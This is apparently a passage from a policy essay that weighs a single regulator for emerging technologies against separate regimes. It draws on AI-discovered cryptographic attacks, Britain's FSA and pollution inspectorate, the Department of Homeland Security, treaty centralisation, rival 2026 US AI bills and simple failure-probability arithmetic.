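A single regime with general authority over research could have supplied such a rule if its legislators had included mathematics. It would also have needed people who could judge the findings. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to do that, so the new regulator would probably have relied on the same officials.

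A coordinator could have publicly cleared up most of the confusion. The cryptographers' group did roughly this for the lattice papers, finding that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. If the group had already existed for a year, investors might have waited for its findings. But neither it nor any other adviser could have forced a company to stop, and nobody knows what would have happened if a company had refused.

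An amended AI law would have closed more of the gap than either. It could require developers to report a serious weakness in widely used cryptography to a named office within days, and allow a short, renewable delay in publication. American courts would probably examine such a delay closely, because publishing mathematics is a form of speech. The office should not be the NSA alone, because a code-breaking agency that learned of a weakness first might prefer to use it for a while before anyone repaired it. Several government agencies already decide together whether to disclose software flaws that officials have found, and Congress could extend that procedure to companies' findings.

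None of these reforms would bind a laboratory in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the United States has already begun to control code-breaking by controlling AI, though outsiders cannot tell what standard it applies.

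### When AI does the research

The same approach could in principle reach many other fields. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes AI as a general-purpose technology for science. An early system, the robot Adam, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and revised its estimates. Newer systems connect language models to laboratory equipment, and one of them, Coscientist, has designed and performed chemistry experiments. King expects great benefits but warns that such systems could link scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

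If most new technologies begin with an AI model, regulating a few AI companies might achieve much of what Baum's single regime would, but only for research that needs one of the controlled models. A developer could refuse to help with dangerous virology or code-breaking, and a regulator could check that it did. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of attempts to make a dangerous organism depend on a controlled model, and that its safeguards stop 90% of those. AI rules would then prevent 54% of all attempts. If small, freely available biology models reduced the share that depends on a controlled model to 30%, the same safeguards would prevent only 27%.

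A check on DNA orders applies regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used. How much a field needs AI rules therefore depends on what has to happen after the discovery. Someone who designs a virus still has to obtain DNA and work in a laboratory, and someone who invents a harmful nanomaterial has to manufacture it. But a new method of breaking codes is ready to use as soon as a computer can run it. Control over AI is most valuable in cryptography because regulators have no later step at which to intervene, and it gives people time to replace the old algorithms.

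An AI regulator would also struggle to judge the results on its own. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because it was only a subtle speed-up. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but human experts often have to check that the theorem means what people think it means. Biological results are harder still to check, because nobody can confirm that a designed virus is dangerous just by running a program.

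Each field therefore still needs its own controls and experts, and AI companies need a duty to alert those experts. Current law imposes that duty only in some cases. If an AI company learned from its model that a common paint ingredient damages the lungs, chemicals law would not require it to warn the EPA, because the company does not make, process or sell the ingredient.

A general rule could close this gap in every field by requiring a developer that learns of a serious hazard through its models to report it to the relevant regulator, or to a default office if no regulator exists. The office could pass on a warning about paint within a day. But if no agency had the power to regulate the technology that caused the hazard, the office could only publish the warning or ask the legislature to act. In that case, a single regime with general authority would have an advantage.

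## How merged institutions have performed

If a single regime worked, it could act on a hazard that no existing agency covers. No government has built one for emerging technologies, so the best evidence comes from other fields where governments have merged institutions. The effect of these mergers is hard to isolate, because governments usually merge agencies after something has gone wrong and tend to change the rules, budgets and leaders at the same time.

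### Lessons from other treaties

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to judge whether one international body should govern AI. It weighs six considerations, including forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution seems most likely to give the desired result.

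| Consideration | Favours | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| **Political power** | One body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| **Efficiency and participation** | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, strain countries with few officials |
| **Slowness and brittleness** | Several bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
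| **Wide membership or strict rules** | Several bodies | Negotiators put few legal obligations into the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the US could join without a Senate vote |
| **Forum shopping** | Depends on design | Rich countries moved intellectual property to the WTO over poorer countries' protests, but campaigners got landmines banned by leaving a slow forum |
| **Coordination** | Depends on design | Separate trade treaties eventually grew together into the WTO, but this took decades |

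The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. This is a good example of the need for central power, because no body had authority over both the ozone and the climate treaties to correct the mistake. Governments did not agree to phase HFCs down until 2016, though they did so by amending the Protocol, without merging any treaties.

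The evidence that having more countries slows negotiations is weaker than it looks. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. But the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO, so it would probably have been slow even with far fewer countries.

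Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a central body may break before it adapts. Lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. A body that survives but achieves little can also block better ones. The WTO, their best example of power, is now also a good example of brittleness. In December 2019 its appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases from any member because one member, the United States, had blocked the appointment of judges.

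They also doubt that a central body can have both wide membership and strict rules, and Wilson's treaty would need both. They suggest that if there were several smaller agreements, powerful countries might join at least some of them.

They conclude that a single body could be better than fragmentation if it is well designed and covers a coherent set of issues, but could be worse if it is badly designed. Until somebody proposes a good design, they would monitor whether the existing bodies cooperate, fill gaps or contradict one another.

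Cihon and colleagues studied only AI, so applying their findings to every emerging technology requires extrapolation. A wider regime would avoid more duplicate meetings, but more would depend on one institution, and the issues it covered would be less closely related. Cihon and colleagues answer the common objection that AI has no settled definition by pointing out that countries run environment and energy ministries without settling exactly where those subjects end. Baum could make the same argument about "emerging" technologies.

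International history is also an imperfect guide to national reforms. According to *Governance Fragmentation*, global governance works differently from national politics and is much more fragmented. A legislature can merge two agencies over their directors' objections, but nobody can merge two treaties over the objections of the countries that joined them.

### One permit for a whole factory

Britain used to have separate inspectors for air, water and waste, so a company could satisfy one inspector by turning its pollution into a kind that another inspector handled. For example, a power station that installs a scrubber to clean its smoke produces solid waste and dirty water instead. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended a single inspectorate in 1976, and the government created one in 1987.

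From 1991 the inspectorate applied "integrated pollution control" to roughly 2,000 of the most polluting industrial processes in England and Wales. Each process needed one authorisation covering air, water and land, much like the factory permits in Davies's proposed department. Companies had to look for the option that did the least damage to the environment as a whole, at a reasonable cost.

British emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2000, but nobody can say how much of the fall came from combining the permits. In the same decade, newly privatised electricity companies replaced much of their coal with gas, which contains almost no sulphur, and a separate EU directive limited emissions from large power stations. The reform was meant to stop companies moving pollution between air, water and land, and national totals do not show whether they stopped.

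The EU adopted a similar directive in 1996. It required countries to coordinate the conditions in each factory's permits but did not require them to merge the authorities responsible. The common rule did not make those authorities equally competent or quick. Existing plants had until October 2007 to comply, but by mid-2006 countries had issued new or updated permits for only about half of them. The EU's highest court later ruled against several governments, including those of Italy, Spain and Sweden.

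The British inspectorate had a good reason to exist, because sulphur kept out of the air could end up in a river or a landfill. Emerging technologies seldom have this problem, because banning a product of one, such as a nanotube, does not usually create a danger in another, such as quantum computing. The closest equivalents are a laboratory that reclassifies its project and a privately built virus designed with AI.

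### Britain's single financial regulator

In 1997 Britain's new government began combining nine financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), mainly because the industries they oversaw were converging. Banks were selling insurance and insurers were running investment funds, so several regulators might each see only part of the same company. A single regulator would see all of it, and companies would have one regulator to deal with. The FSA received its full powers at the end of 2001.

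In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended heavily on short-term borrowing. It was Britain's first run on a high-street bank in more than a century. The FSA's own auditors found serious failures in how it had supervised the bank. A year after the run, the government had to rescue the much larger Royal Bank of Scotland.

According to the FSA's 2011 report on that second failure, executives brought 61 major topics to its board between January 2006 and July 2007, and only one concerned the financial soundness of banks. The merged regulator was also responsible for how companies treated their customers, and this work had taken up far more of its leaders' attention. A single regulator for emerging technologies could similarly neglect rare warnings about pathogens if it received complaints about chatbots every day.

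But the merger did not cause the financial crisis, and it may not have been the main reason the FSA missed the danger. Ministers wanted light regulation, and in 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair complained publicly that businesses found the FSA too restrictive. The FSA also shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England. Other countries' results show no clear link to regulatory structure either. The United States had several banking regulators and suffered many bank failures, while Canada, where one federal office supervised both banks and insurers, had none.

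Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work by task rather than bringing back the nine old regulators. One new body checks the soundness of banks and insurers, and another regulates how financial companies behave towards customers and markets. The equivalent for emerging technologies would be one body for catastrophic risks in every field and another for ordinary harm to consumers. Neither Baum nor most defenders of separate regimes have considered this arrangement.

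Some shared functions also outlived the merged regulator. The FSA's creators combined several complaints schemes into one ombudsman and several compensation funds into one scheme, and both are still running. Bank and insurance customers can still use the same complaints service.

### Twenty-two agencies in one department

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress wanted one department to protect the borders, share information and prepare for attacks, but it left out the FBI and the CIA, which gathered much of the relevant intelligence.

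The Government Accountability Office (GAO) rated the merger of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security high risk in 2003. GAO's *DHS Management* explains that several of the agencies already had major management problems. By 2013 GAO thought the department had made considerable progress in becoming a single organisation, according to HSToday. But in March 2025 GAO testified that problems with information technology and financial management had persisted since the department's first year. The department still had not fully dealt with 36 recommendations about fragmentation, duplication and overlap.

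Personnel systems should have been among the easiest to share, since border guards and disaster planners both need to be paid. The department began consolidating these systems in 2003. OrangeSlices AI's *GAO* describes a later audit that still found duplicate systems and paper-based processes. The earlier cost example assumed that a merger removes duplication at once, but here it lasted many years.

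It is much harder to measure whether the merger made the country safer. The country has not had another foreign attack on the scale of 2001, but the government also reformed the FBI, strengthened airport security and fought wars abroad. Nobody can observe what the 22 agencies would have achieved separately with the same money.

A 2026 dispute showed another drawback of putting unrelated work in one department. After federal officers killed two American citizens in Minnesota, Democrats refused to fund immigration enforcement without reforms. Funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed for 76 days, the longest agency shutdown in American history, according to NEPM's *Congress ends record shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

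The immigration enforcement agencies at the centre of the DHS shutdown never lost their funding, because a 2025 law had already provided it. Schwartz's *DHS shutdown ends after 76 days, GOP climbdown* lists the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the disaster agency FEMA and airport security among those that had to wait for a new bill. Congress ended the lapse by funding them separately from immigration enforcement. An independent disaster agency would probably have avoided this lapse, although budget disputes can close independent agencies too.

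### Does the political fight happen only once?

Baum argued that a single regime could handle the political challenges "once for every emerging technology". The homeland security merger is a poor example of this, even though Congress created the department within six months of President Bush's proposal. Congress combined the agencies but kept its own committees. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees overseeing the new department. The department also needs money from Congress every year, so its opponents can challenge it each time.

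A regime for emerging technologies would first have to pass Congress, where legislating on AI alone has been difficult. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how it combined provisions from several bipartisan bills, on subjects as varied as fraud, education and the energy efficiency of data centres. Saxena reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The two split it up for that reason, though Obernolte still hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December.

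Bundling also gave more people a reason to object. An industry group attacked the draft's compulsory audits as a danger to trade secrets, while AI safety groups supported them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of this override. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that civil society, safety advocates and labour groups also criticised the override.

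By early December Congress had several rival proposals. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

| Proposal | Department in charge | Main power | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Commerce | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |
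| **MONITOR Act** | Commerce | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | No Republican backer |
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | Commerce | Independent evaluators, and government power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards; Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not joined |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Homeland Security | Orders to slow or shut down a system | May not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began inside a test |

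The three Commerce proposals have a lot in common, and none would override stronger state laws, so a compromise may be emerging. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have no clear consensus on the core ideas. They also disagree about state laws and about whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

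Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a Republican president can veto their bills. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

All four proposals cover only AI. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, even limits "catastrophic risk" to risks involving a frontier AI model. A bill that added synthetic biology, nanomaterials and neurotechnology would also involve farmers, drug companies, chemical manufacturers and the committees that deal with them.

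Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five fields has one group of opponents with a 30% chance of blocking any bill that affects it. If Congress considers a separate bill for each field, 3.5 of them pass on average. A single bill covering all five fields has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of passing if the groups act independently, so on average fewer than one field would be regulated. The single bill could do better if supporters from different fields traded votes, but it would need a 70% chance of passing to match the separate bills.

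Baum's argument works better for fields that do not exist yet. They have no companies, unions or committee chairs to defend them, so a general power might be easier to pass now than after an industry has developed.

### Keeping the people who know each other

Baum's argument about relationships allowed for some that are specific to each technology. The merged institutions suggest that these are easy to lose.

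In less than three years, three different heads of department at the FSA were responsible for the bank Northern Rock, and two of their departments dealt mainly with insurers. The merger gave the bank a single regulator throughout, as intended, but the people supervising it changed and did not always specialise in banks.

FEMA's experience was similar. Before the merger, it helped state and local officials prepare for and respond to disasters, but the department then moved much of the preparation work to another office. After the disastrous response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave most of that work back to FEMA. The merger was one cause of the poor response, but state and city officials also made serious mistakes, and FEMA had performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent.

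A merged regulator could avoid some of this by keeping the same specialists on the same companies and laboratories for years. That would preserve the relationships but save less effort than Baum hoped, because the specialists would not be interchangeable.

### Many small failures or one large one

Cihon and colleagues observe that a decentralised system fails as badly as a central one only if all its parts fail at once. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of five separate regimes has a 10% chance of failing in some period, independently of the others, and that a single regime has a 10% chance of failing completely. The average number of unprotected fields is the same, at half a field (5 × 0.1), but the risks are very different:

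| Fields that must fail to cause a catastrophe | Chance with five separate regimes | Chance with one regime |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 10% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9⁵, and the 0.001% is 0.1⁵. If one lapse is enough for a catastrophe, as it might be with an engineered pathogen, the single regime is about four times as safe. For separate regimes to be as safe, each would need a failure rate of about 2%. If a catastrophe requires failures in at least two fields, the separate regimes are already slightly safer.

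The single regime's advantage in the first row depends on the generous assumption that it protects either every field or none. Real agencies often fail in one division while the others keep working. If a merged regime had five divisions, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would again be 41%.

The safety of separate regimes also depends on the optimistic assumption that they fail independently. Their failures may share a cause, such as a government that cuts every regulator's budget. Suppose that half of each regime's 10% risk comes from one event that disables all five. The chance of at least one failure then falls from 41% to about 28%, but the chance that all five fail rises from 0.001% to 5%. Before 2008, American banks had several separate regulators, and most of them underestimated the same danger in the mortgage market.
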